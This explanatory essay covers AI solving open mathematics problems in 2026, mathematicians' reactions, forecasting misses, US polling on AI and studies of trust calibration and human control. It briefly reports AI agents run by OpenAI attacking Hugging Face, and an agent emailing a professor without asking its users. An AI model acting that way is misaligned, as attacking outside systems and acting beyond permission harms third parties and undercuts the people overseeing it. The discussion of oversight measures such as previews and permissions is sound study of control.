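In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points on a flat surface, a question known as the unit-distance problem. An internal OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the best known ones, refuting what most mathematicians had believed. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it a "spectacular solution", according to The Washington Post. At this stage, people could follow what the machine had done and build on it. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that within a week human researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture.

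A reporter for Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians in July at their profession's main congress in Philadelphia (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). He was surprised that many were optimistic about their own work. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student, used AI to search the literature and fill gaps in proofs, but wanted it to work on his ideas rather than replace them. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University said that people felt less threatened by AI as a powerful search engine than by AI that proved results itself, and that early-career mathematicians were generally more anxious.

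Two winners of that year's Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, disagreed about what would come next. Yu Deng expected people to supply theories and ideas while AI handled the technical details, and said mathematicians would redefine which details were technical as AI improved. Jacob Tsimerman, who was joining OpenAI's safety team, replied in effect that people had been redefining AI's limits this way for years. They had said that AI would never do mathematics, and then that it would do contest problems but never research.

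Deng's strategy resembles the way people in Santoro and Monin's studies gave more weight to human qualities that machines lacked. The strategy had worked before, when mathematicians stopped treating long calculations as research once computers could do them. But it depends on people finding valuable work that machines can't do, and finding it at least as fast as machines improve. The congress interviews are weak evidence about the whole profession, because mathematicians who had already become discouraged were less likely to travel to Philadelphia.

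Other mathematicians described more personal reactions that summer. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London spent a day using a public OpenAI model on routine work that would once have taken him weeks. He felt more like a conductor than a whole orchestra, and expected that colleagues who adapted would find "boundless possibilities". Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, twice watched a model solve a problem on its first attempt that he had spent some time on. He was glad to see the answers but found the experience "very strange and not particularly pleasant". He worried more that the literature might grow enormously with no human community left to understand it.

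By then more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed the Leiden Declaration, which a working group released in June with the backing of the International Mathematical Union. It calls for researchers to disclose their use of AI, protect authors' rights and keep people responsible for results. The mathematician Kirwin Hampshire thought such documents avoided the real loss, and called the declaration "a well-muffled scream". Creating new mathematics was close to a religious experience for him, and he found little comfort in being allowed to keep writing proofs for fun.

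### The fight over credit

Questions of disclosure and credit became urgent in September, when two groups announced results about fluid flow on the same day. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used AI to show that certain equations for fluids can break down in finite time. OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Both groups used Lean, a program that checks proofs. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog, reported that OpenAI had fully formalized its results in Lean, while Buckmaster held back a fourth result because its check had not finished.

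Buckmaster said that OpenAI had pressed him not to credit Alpöge, who worked for a competitor. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher he accused, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Buckmaster also suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which the company denied. He was also unhappy with his own papers and, according to Mint, apologised for publishing one that "can only be described as AI slop". He blamed the rush to publish on outside pressure.

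The same week, 25 leading mathematicians signed an open letter that treated this rush as a general problem. They wrote that AI companies often announced solutions without leaving time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. They saw solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, which companies may damage if they optimise for the number of problems solved. At the end of August, David Bessis had asked in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) who has an incentive to "sort out the mess" after someone announces a major proof in a casual tweet.

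These mathematicians objected mainly to the companies' decisions. OpenAI could address those objections without weakening its models, and to some extent it did. It withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers there complained. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI also helped set up an independent group of mathematicians to advise it.

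### Seven hundred papers in one night

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering hundreds of open problems. They included progress related to three of the Clay Institute's remaining Millennium Prize Problems. Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for Daily Maverick, counts more than 372 full or partial proofs, about 300 of them formally verified. He says each took about three hours of computing time.

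Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, cried so hard that night that he woke his daughter. "They have annihilated my field of research," he told the journalist Derek Thompson. He later wrote that AI had solved, all at once, every major open problem he had mentioned publicly in lectures, papers or grant proposals. He had expected it to solve a few of them eventually.

His account appeared on *Proofs and Prompts*, a blog that soon had well over a hundred testimonies. Sidley's column quotes several. Matt Zaremsky, who had spent four years on one conjecture, compared his group to archaeologists who slowly uncover a dinosaur skeleton until a rich company dynamites the site and hands them the bones. Alain Valette said that the questions that had guided 46 years of his career were gone. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, mourned the years she had expected to spend thinking about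 her problem more than the answer itself.

Some of the losses were practical. Chu had to rewrite a grant proposal due the following week, and Tristan Humbert, who was applying for research posts, spent the morning replacing a plan that no longer made sense. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, compared the release to a spoiler that nobody can unhear, and said he was horrified that it had casually destroyed years of patient work by students and junior researchers.

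Sidley sympathises but thinks another company would soon have done the same. That may be true of finding the solutions, but it is a poor defence of how OpenAI released them. If OpenAI had privately told the people working on each problem a month earlier, they would still have lost the chance to solve it first. But Chu and Humbert would have had time to change their plans, and Zaremsky's group might have published what it had.

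The testimonies are good evidence that some mathematicians grieved, and they describe what those mathematicians thought they had lost. They can't show how common this was, because the contributors chose to write and Sidley chose which testimonies to quote. Mathematicians who were delighted by the release, or whose fields it barely touched, had less reason to contribute. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, who had broken down in several interviews, said most of his colleagues were somewhere in the stages of grief, with some already accepting what had happened. He also said a colleague had compared the new models to a telescope, because people still decide where to point it.

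David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, notes in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026) that OpenAI has already retracted some of the mathematics papers because of mistakes. Even the formally checked papers need some caution, because a proof in Lean can pass every logical check and still prove a slightly different statement than intended, or rely on an extra assumption. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reported in November that people had recently found such flaws in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs.

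### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in mathematics. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had developed over about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He had chosen the general direction, starting from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. But he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

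The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Reviewers had to run the code and confirm that the theorem it proved was the Riemann hypothesis, with no additional assumptions. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* predicted this would take weeks, but the Lean community did it in a day. It used several proof checkers, some written in different programming languages, so that a bug in one would be unlikely to appear in the others. Its joint statement, which appears in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifies "both the statement and the proof". According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

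Alpöge had also claimed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same prediction for a wider family of functions. Large parts of number theory depend on it. The certificate mentions only the original hypothesis, so the broader claim has weaker support.

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that no journal had published a complete account that people could read. It also reported that Alpöge had apologised for joking that the proof was 250,000 pages long, a figure that several news outlets had repeated as fact. The Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. The institute normally requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, and its president said the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

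James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" to get it from an AI, according to International Business Times. Others objected to Alpöge's decision to publish when he did. In a news report that appears in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

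Conrad had supervised the doctoral thesis of Alessandro Masullo, who had spent almost 12 years on a proof of his own. It became public the same day, still unfinished. Masullo had avoided AI, partly because he feared that a model might pass on his ideas without crediting him. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that his draft is 900 pages long. Mathematicians could certify the machine's 17 million lines in a day, but they are still checking Masullo's draft and need months to judge it, even though they can read it.

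### Was understanding always the goal?

Many mathematicians have responded that a verified answer was never what they really wanted. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the real product of mathematical work is human understanding, and calls theorems and proofs the residue. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that something counts as a proof only if people can share, follow and gain insight from it, a definition by which nobody has yet proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI.

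Mathematicians who define their work by understanding face an obvious suspicion that they changed the definition because the machine won. Manderscheid, who also puts understanding first, concedes that over the past century mathematicians came to give more prestige to the solution than to the understanding. Nobody offered a million dollars for a clear explanation of a known theorem. The profession is rather late in telling young researchers that understanding matters more, since they learned from its rewards that what mattered was solving a problem first.

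The argument predates these results. In March, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection. Famous problems are useful as tests because, in the past, nobody could solve one without learning something. AI may have broken the link between solving a problem and learning from it, as a student does by copying homework answers.

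I find the claim about value more convincing than the one about definitions. The Lean certificate gives mathematicians excellent grounds to believe the Riemann hypothesis, and it seems odd to deny that this is a proof of some kind. But mathematicians can do much more with the proof once someone explains why it works. Tao calls this work digestion, and at the July congress he predicted that proofs would soon arrive faster than people could process them. Manderscheid thinks doctoral students should now have to digest and explain results as well as find them. Whether this becomes a respected career depends on whether universities hire and promote people for it.

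### What separates the three cases

The pace of change differed greatly among chess, Go and mathematics. Chess engines improved gradually for 20 years after Kasparov's defeat, so players could adjust a little at a time. The shock to Go players came in a single week, but their situation then changed little from year to year. Mathematicians went from the unit-distance result to the Riemann hypothesis in six months, and any view they formed about what AI couldn't do was soon out of date. In the summer, The Decoder's survey of the field described the remaining Millennium problems as just as far out of reach for AI as for people, and within weeks OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result.

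Sidley thinks that anyone following AI closely should have seen this coming, but the warnings were mixed. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that a model had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had only found existing solutions in the literature, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. A mathematician who remembered this could reasonably have discounted the next announcement. In January 2026 Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who follows AI closely, judged that models were at about the level of contest problems. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) points out that this assessment was obsolete by May. Stronger evidence of progress came from a team called First Proof, which gave AI companies ten small unpublished results to prove within a week. Five of the OpenAI model's proofs appeared to be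 correct, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

Access to the machines also differed. Chess and Go professionals could soon train with programs stronger than any human opponent. Mathematicians could pay for capable models, as Neckrasov did, but the results that upset them most came from internal models that only the companies' staff could use, so Duminil-Copin could not have used the October model to work on his own problems first.

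What people can learn from the machine also matters. A Go program shows players a better move on a board they already understand, and they can try it in their next game. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to AlphaGo's famous move against Lee. The shock may be similar, but the proof is harder to learn from. Go players could study Move 37 the same evening, whereas mathematicians still have to extract the ideas from 17 million lines of code.

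These differences matter more in mathematics than they would in a game, because a theorem can be proved for the first time only once. Two chess players can start a new game however many times an engine has beaten them both, and each still has a human opponent to defeat. Strogatz said that mathematicians are losing the chance to be the hero who cracks a problem and explains it to the world. If AI writes readable proofs and everyone gets access to it, mathematicians may learn as much from it as Go players seem to have done, but that will not restore the discovery Zaremsky lost.

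## Do people foresee rapid AI progress, and how do they respond to it?

Many Americans, like mathematicians, expected AI to move more slowly. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March 2026, 51% of American adults thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% thought it was developing more slowly. This may be partly because people are bad at judging a certain kind of growth.

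### Why fast growth surprises people

Something grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor each period, like a debt that doubles each year. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that had grown this way for several years and asked them to predict its value for 1979. Ninety per cent of them predicted less than half the correct value.

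*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* describes these errors with a simple formula. If a series follows the equation y = e^(bx), each step multiplies it by e^b. People predicted as if each step multiplied it by αe^(βb), where α was 1 or slightly more and β was usually below 0.2. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, people would expect a quantity that doubles every year to grow by only about 15% a year. After five years, it would be 32 times its original size, but they would expect it only to have doubled.

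In that paper, seeing more of the series did not help, but a different presentation can. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people made considerably smaller errors when they saw a falling series instead of a rising one. A planner might, for example, show how much road is left for each car rather than how many cars there are. *Intuition and exponential growth* compared two descriptions of the same epidemic, which would reach nearly a million cases in 30 days. The median guess was 15,000 among people told that cases grew by 26% a day, and 256,000 among those told that cases doubled every three days. Doubling times are therefore a better way to describe AI progress to the public, though even the second group's median was only about a quarter of the right answer.

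Some low forecasts may reflect a reasonable expectation that growth will slow. Someone who saw pollution soaring in 1974, for example, might have expected the government to intervene. But people also underestimate growth that has already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses formed almost a straight line, too high at the start and too low at the end, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Correcting this error increased people's support for social distancing.

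### What forecasters expected and what happened

Specialists have also underestimated AI, though not always. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament for 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

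The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate all new technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than an algorithm that just extended the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel on AI. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the test was so small that solving a few more problems raised the score a lot. According to a reader's comment on the article, it had 15 problems. GPT-5.2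 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

A forecast from spring 2026 went wrong even faster, according to figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR, a research organisation, measures the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. On 20 April the record was 1.5 hours. Panellists then predicted the record for the end of 2026, with median answers of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

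The classic bias does not explain this miss very well. The experts predicted a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, which means doubling about every seven months, so they did expect exponential growth. They underestimated how fast it would be, or did not allow for how far a single new model could raise the record.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about a year after the forecast. Spreading the 60% evenly over 15 years would have given 2026 only about 4%, though an early success does not refute the forecast.

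Other forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the predictions of 421 people for the end of 2025.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
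| Real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters mostly came from the audience of a website about AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They predicted most of the test scores fairly well. Their forecasts were much too low for cybersecurity and revenue, and too high for how many Americans would name technology as their top concern. Following AI closely seems to have helped them predict model performance more than public opinion.

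Forecasters have changed their minds only a little about how important AI will be. The institute asked its panel twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Such small changes may be reasonable, since a model can do far better on a programming test than anyone expected without changing most people's lives.

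### How public opinion moved

News reports have quoted a sharp rise in the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good, based on Quinnipiac's telephone polls. The latest of these polls surveyed 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, 2026, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. It asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac University (2026) compares the answers with those to the same questions in an April 2025 poll.

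| Share of American adults | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |
| AI will do more good than harm in daily life | 38% | 34% |
| No opinion on harm or good | 18% | 11% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| Worried that AI will make their own job obsolete (workers only) | 21% | 30% |
| Trust information from AI most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% |
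| AI affects their daily life "a lot" or "some" | 53% | 50% |
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |

Between the two polls, the share of Americans expecting more harm rose by 11 points, while the share expecting more good fell by four and the share with no opinion fell by seven. The polls questioned different people, so they can't show how individuals' views changed, but many Americans may have been forming a view for the first time rather than giving up an optimistic one.

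Far more people used AI for research, but trust in its answers barely changed, which is another case of reliance rising without a similar rise in trust.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults, conducted between 22 and 28 June 2026, on how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years. Concern kept rising among adults under 30, and 55% of them are now mainly concerned.

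One pollster found a trend in the other direction. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (July 2026) reports that the share of people who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years to about four in ten. It also reports that 42% of voters expect AI to be more helpful and 39% expect it to be more harmful. The essay gives few details about the sample or the question wording. People may also expect AI to do harm without feeling worried about it, so both trends can be real.

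### Mistrust of AI that works

These polls were about AI in general, and people could have had its failures in mind. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* describes an experiment about its successes. In it, 744 American adults read extracts from news articles about advances in AI in linguistics, medicine and personal relationships. Another 747 read about advances in the same fields that did not involve AI. For linguistics, the first group read about ChatGPT and the second about how babies learn a language.

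People trusted the AI advances much less. The gap was largest for dating and smallest for medicine. Differences in people's emotions, their understanding and how useful they thought the advance was to society accounted for 90% of the gap in medicine, 64% in dating and 46% in linguistics. Fear mattered most in linguistics, a lack of excitement in medicine, and seeing less benefit in dating.

One weakness of the comparison is that the articles differed in more than whether they involved AI. Findings about how babies learn words don't threaten anyone's job or require anyone to rely on a product. The researchers also chose what people read but not what they felt, so some readers may have been afraid because they already distrusted AI. The experiment is therefore good evidence that impressive AI news can meet with mistrust, but weaker evidence that calming people's fears would remove that mistrust.

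People also want a human involved when AI does well. Quinnipiac asked what people would prefer if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 14% the human alone, and 81% both. A Quinnipiac academic took this as a sign of low trust, but the question compared the AI only with a human working alone, and someone could reasonably think the two together would catch more than either.

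Pew's health survey, covered in CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims*, found a similar limit. More than half of respondents were open to AI analysing scans and test results under a professional's supervision, but 41% did not want AI to make a diagnosis on its own. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), a summer survey of 5,154 adults, states the same preference in its title, although its online sample was not random.

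But "control" means different things in these surveys. Patients want a doctor to make the final decision. In the Foundation for American Innovation's essay, 86% of business owners and executives wanted full ownership and control of their AI systems and data, partly because they worry about competitors. Voters in the same essay tended to worry more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control. The essay argues that these two worries overlap, because a worker who might lose a job to AI is also losing control over their career. That is fair, but a government could protect every job and still supervise AI systems badly.

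### How institutions responded in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not immediately trace the attack to its own agents. Pauses in training followed. Like disconnecting Knight Capital's trading program, a pause limits the damage but also stops useful work.

Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that by October, leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. President Trump resisted, arguing that China would gain an advantage. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that he had called the warnings a "hoax", but in September he met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.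 Local politicians also became involved. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, with signs calling for restrictions.

Most of the public wanted outside oversight of AI companies rather than self-policing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the 2,051 adults it surveyed from 16 to 18 September tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves. In a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, 86% supported independent safety standards for the companies. Boston 25 News covered an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump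 was handling AI.

Few people wanted to stop AI. Most people in the CBS survey wanted to slow it down, but most also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China. The United States can do both only if China also slows down, which American voters cannot control.

The autumn's politics also left some people feeling that they had no say. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the Associated Press poll, imagined driverless lorries running up and down his motorway day and night. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. He felt this lack of control before any AI system had taken anything from him.

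### What changed people's minds?

The July attack cannot explain the rise in pessimism that Quinnipiac measured, because that rise had happened by March. Polls also show little sign that the attack made more people want AI to slow down. Between 29 May and 1 June, 65% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% said it was developing too fast. The questions differed slightly, and about 12% of YouGov's respondents did not choose any of the three speeds, compared with almost none in October, so comparing the two polls could miss a small change.

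Opinion in the two parties may also have moved in opposite directions, which the averages would not show. Among Republicans, 66% thought AI was moving too quickly in YouGov's poll, but only about half did in October. Among Democrats, the share was 71% before the attack and about three-quarters after it. Trump's opposition to a slowdown might have reassured his supporters while the attack alarmed other people, but two polls with different methods are weak evidence for that.

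The incidents may have had more influence on which dangers people think about. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, reported by The Pulse of NH, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, while 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing. Without results for the same question from before July, it is unclear how much of the concern about hacking was new.

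Worry about jobs fits the timing better. Between Quinnipiac's two polls, the share of Americans expecting fewer jobs rose by 14 points, slightly more than the rise in the share expecting harm. In the CBS survey, opinions did not closely follow age or party, but people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. However, people who are gloomy about AI in general could give both answers. Most workers are not worried about their own jobs, so many seem to be concerned about the country rather than themselves.

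People's own experience of AI's abilities looks like a weaker cause of the change. They used AI more in 2026 than in 2025, but did not say that it affected their daily lives more or that they trusted its answers less. An Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 adults in February and March found that 34% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. Using AI a lot may make people like it, or people who like AI may use it more. Either way, it is hard to attribute the change to users being alarmed by what they saw AI do.

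Still, the capability and jobs explanations are compatible. People expect AI to take jobs because they believe it can do them, or soon will. They may have got that belief from the news, since almost half of Quinnipiac's respondents said AI affected their daily lives only a little or not at all. Brookings describes news coverage of AI as mostly neutral, which counts against the idea that hostile journalists turned the public against it. But even a neutral report that a company has replaced its call centre with AI could worry readers. The Brookings experiment cannot show how much coverage matters, because everyone in it read some kind of news.

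Of the possible explanations for the change up to March 2026, job worries therefore have the most support and the incidents have the least. The evidence will remain circumstantial as long as pollsters only compare yearly averages. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could check whether the respondents who began to expect job losses after 2024 were the ones who later became more concerned about AI.

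## Which measures keep trust accurate and control effective?

Most Americans want people to keep AI under control, but a person in charge may not know when to step in or be able to. A measure should therefore keep people's trust in line with the system's actual performance and ensure they can still change what happens. A monthly report on the agent's mistakes might make the manager's trust more accurate, but it wouldn't let them stop any emails. A button that recalls sent emails would give them control without helping them identify the bad ones. Some measures do neither and only make people feel more in charge.

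Most experiments on such measures used systems that made ordinary mistakes or failed, so they are weak evidence about systems that do better than expected.

### Showing uncertainty and known limits

A system's answer usually looks the same whether it is reliable or not. A confidence score or a list of known weaknesses is meant to show people when to follow the system and when to check it.

Ventura and colleagues tested this with their skin lesion classifier. For each lesion, participants saw the system's estimate of how likely melanoma was, how closely the picture resembled the training pictures, and which parts of the picture had influenced the estimate. Five groups received different introductions beforehand. The first saw no example predictions, the second saw confident ones, the third saw unconfident ones, and the last two saw one of each. The fifth group also learned that slightly rotating,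 blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot.

Learning about this weakness had a small, inconsistent effect. The researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of the system's performance. On three of them, the fifth group differed from the group without examples in how closely its trust in individual predictions matched performance. The two groups did not differ reliably in their trust in the system as a whole. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference.

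Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introductions they had read beforehand. The set of 15 cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance, and the introductions added about 3%. But part of this gap arises because the system was more accurate on some sets than on others, so a person who gave every prediction the same rating would look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another. For the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introductions added 5.4%.

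People's ratings did not get closer to the system's performance as they went through the cases. They had little chance to learn, because nobody told them which predictions were right. The manager could do better by testing the agent on fifty old complaints whose outcomes are already known. The experiment only had participants rate predictions, so it did not test whether knowing a system's limits helps people control it.

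### Warnings, explanations and corrections

A system could warn users only when they seem to trust it too much, instead of telling everyone about its limits at the start. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a chatbot designed to do this. The chatbot estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the user trusts it and how much trust it deserves. If the first estimate exceeds the second by more than a set margin (0.06 for legal work, for example), the chatbot treats this as overtrust and displays a warning: "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes."

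Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, which produced 144 recorded steps. Without telling them, a researcher inserted flaws into some answers and sometimes had the chatbot add a correction or an explanation.

The warning had almost no visible effect, and people were no more likely to revise their trust with it on the screen than without it. When the warning appeared by itself during overtrust, the estimate of the user's trust did not change on 21 of 26 steps. When trust seemed well calibrated and the design called for no warning, the estimate did not change on 19 of 29 steps.

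This is not very surprising, because the warning applied equally to every answer and gave people no reason to doubt any particular one. The chatbot's rules also called for some intervention on 103 of the 144 steps, and people soon stop noticing a message that appears too often. However, the estimate of trust was crude, because about 85% of it depended on whether the user accepted or rejected answers. Someone who heeded the warning, checked the answer carefully and then accepted it would seem unaffected.

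Corrections narrowed the gap between the two estimates all six times the researcher used them when people trusted the chatbot too much. This result follows largely from the method, because the researcher recorded each correction as evidence that the chatbot deserved more trust. Explanations that added background information narrowed the gap on one of four occasions. On three of the four, they raised the trust of people who already trusted the chatbot too much. Ding and colleagues do not claim that either method caused the changes, because there were so few cases and the researcher chose when to intervene.

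Explanations can help when they give people something to check. If the agent explains that it offered a refund because the parcel arrived nine days late, the manager can look up the delivery date. If it says only that refunds are best practice, the manager has nothing to check, but may still find the answer more convincing. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which explanations raised trust without reliably improving decisions. So the extra trust that explanations produced on the dating site was not a success in itself.

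People can guard against a persuasive explanation by deciding for themselves before they see the AI's answer. Ventura and colleagues report that this reduced overreliance in earlier research, even when explanations were available. A manager who has already decided to answer a complaint with a voucher will notice that the agent chose a refund and ask why. But if the manager has to decide every complaint first, the agent saves them little work beyond typing.

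### Letting people adjust the result

Another approach is to let people change the system's output. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested whether this would make people more willing to use an algorithm they knew was imperfect.

Participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real students on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, and they earned more for being accurate. They knew that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

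The second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could change.

| Largest change allowed to each forecast | Share who chose the model | Average change made by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

In both experiments, people who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them relied on the model. But a change of two percentiles gives hardly any actual control when the typical error is 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result rather than a lot. A very small adjustment may work mainly by making people feel less bound by the model, although the experiments did not measure that feeling directly.

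The effect on trust is harder to judge. In the first two experiments, people relied on the model more, but the researchers found no notable differences in their confidence in it. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were more likely to believe that the model was better than they were. They were usually right, but the model was no better for them than for anyone else. Letting people adjust forecasts might well make them think more highly of a bad model too.

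Tight limits on how much people can change an algorithm's forecasts have an advantage, because those changes often make the forecasts worse. But a limit of two percentiles stops someone from correcting an obvious error, such as a forecast based on another student's records. Designers can give people real control over an algorithm and still have most of them use it. In the first experiment, 73% of the participants who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount chose to use the algorithm.

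### Previews, permissions and prompt fatigue

A preview shows people what a system is about to do, and a confirmation step makes it wait until they agree. Together they give people real control if the system does wait and people read and understand what they approve. The students whose agent emailed a professor without asking wanted both, but their preference does not show that previews prevent mistakes.

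Pochampally and colleagues propose that users set permissions by type of action. An agent might always ask before sending an email, never ask before searching files, and ask once about saving files and remember the answer. The manager could let the agent write any number of drafts but require approval for every refund. The agent would also keep a visible log of the files it touched, so people could spot side effects without approving each one.

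Nobody has tested these settings either, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Previews slow the agent down. In a long task, the fifth step may depend on the result of the fourth, so the agent may be unable to show the whole plan in advance. If there are too many settings, people may give up and allow everything or forbid everything.

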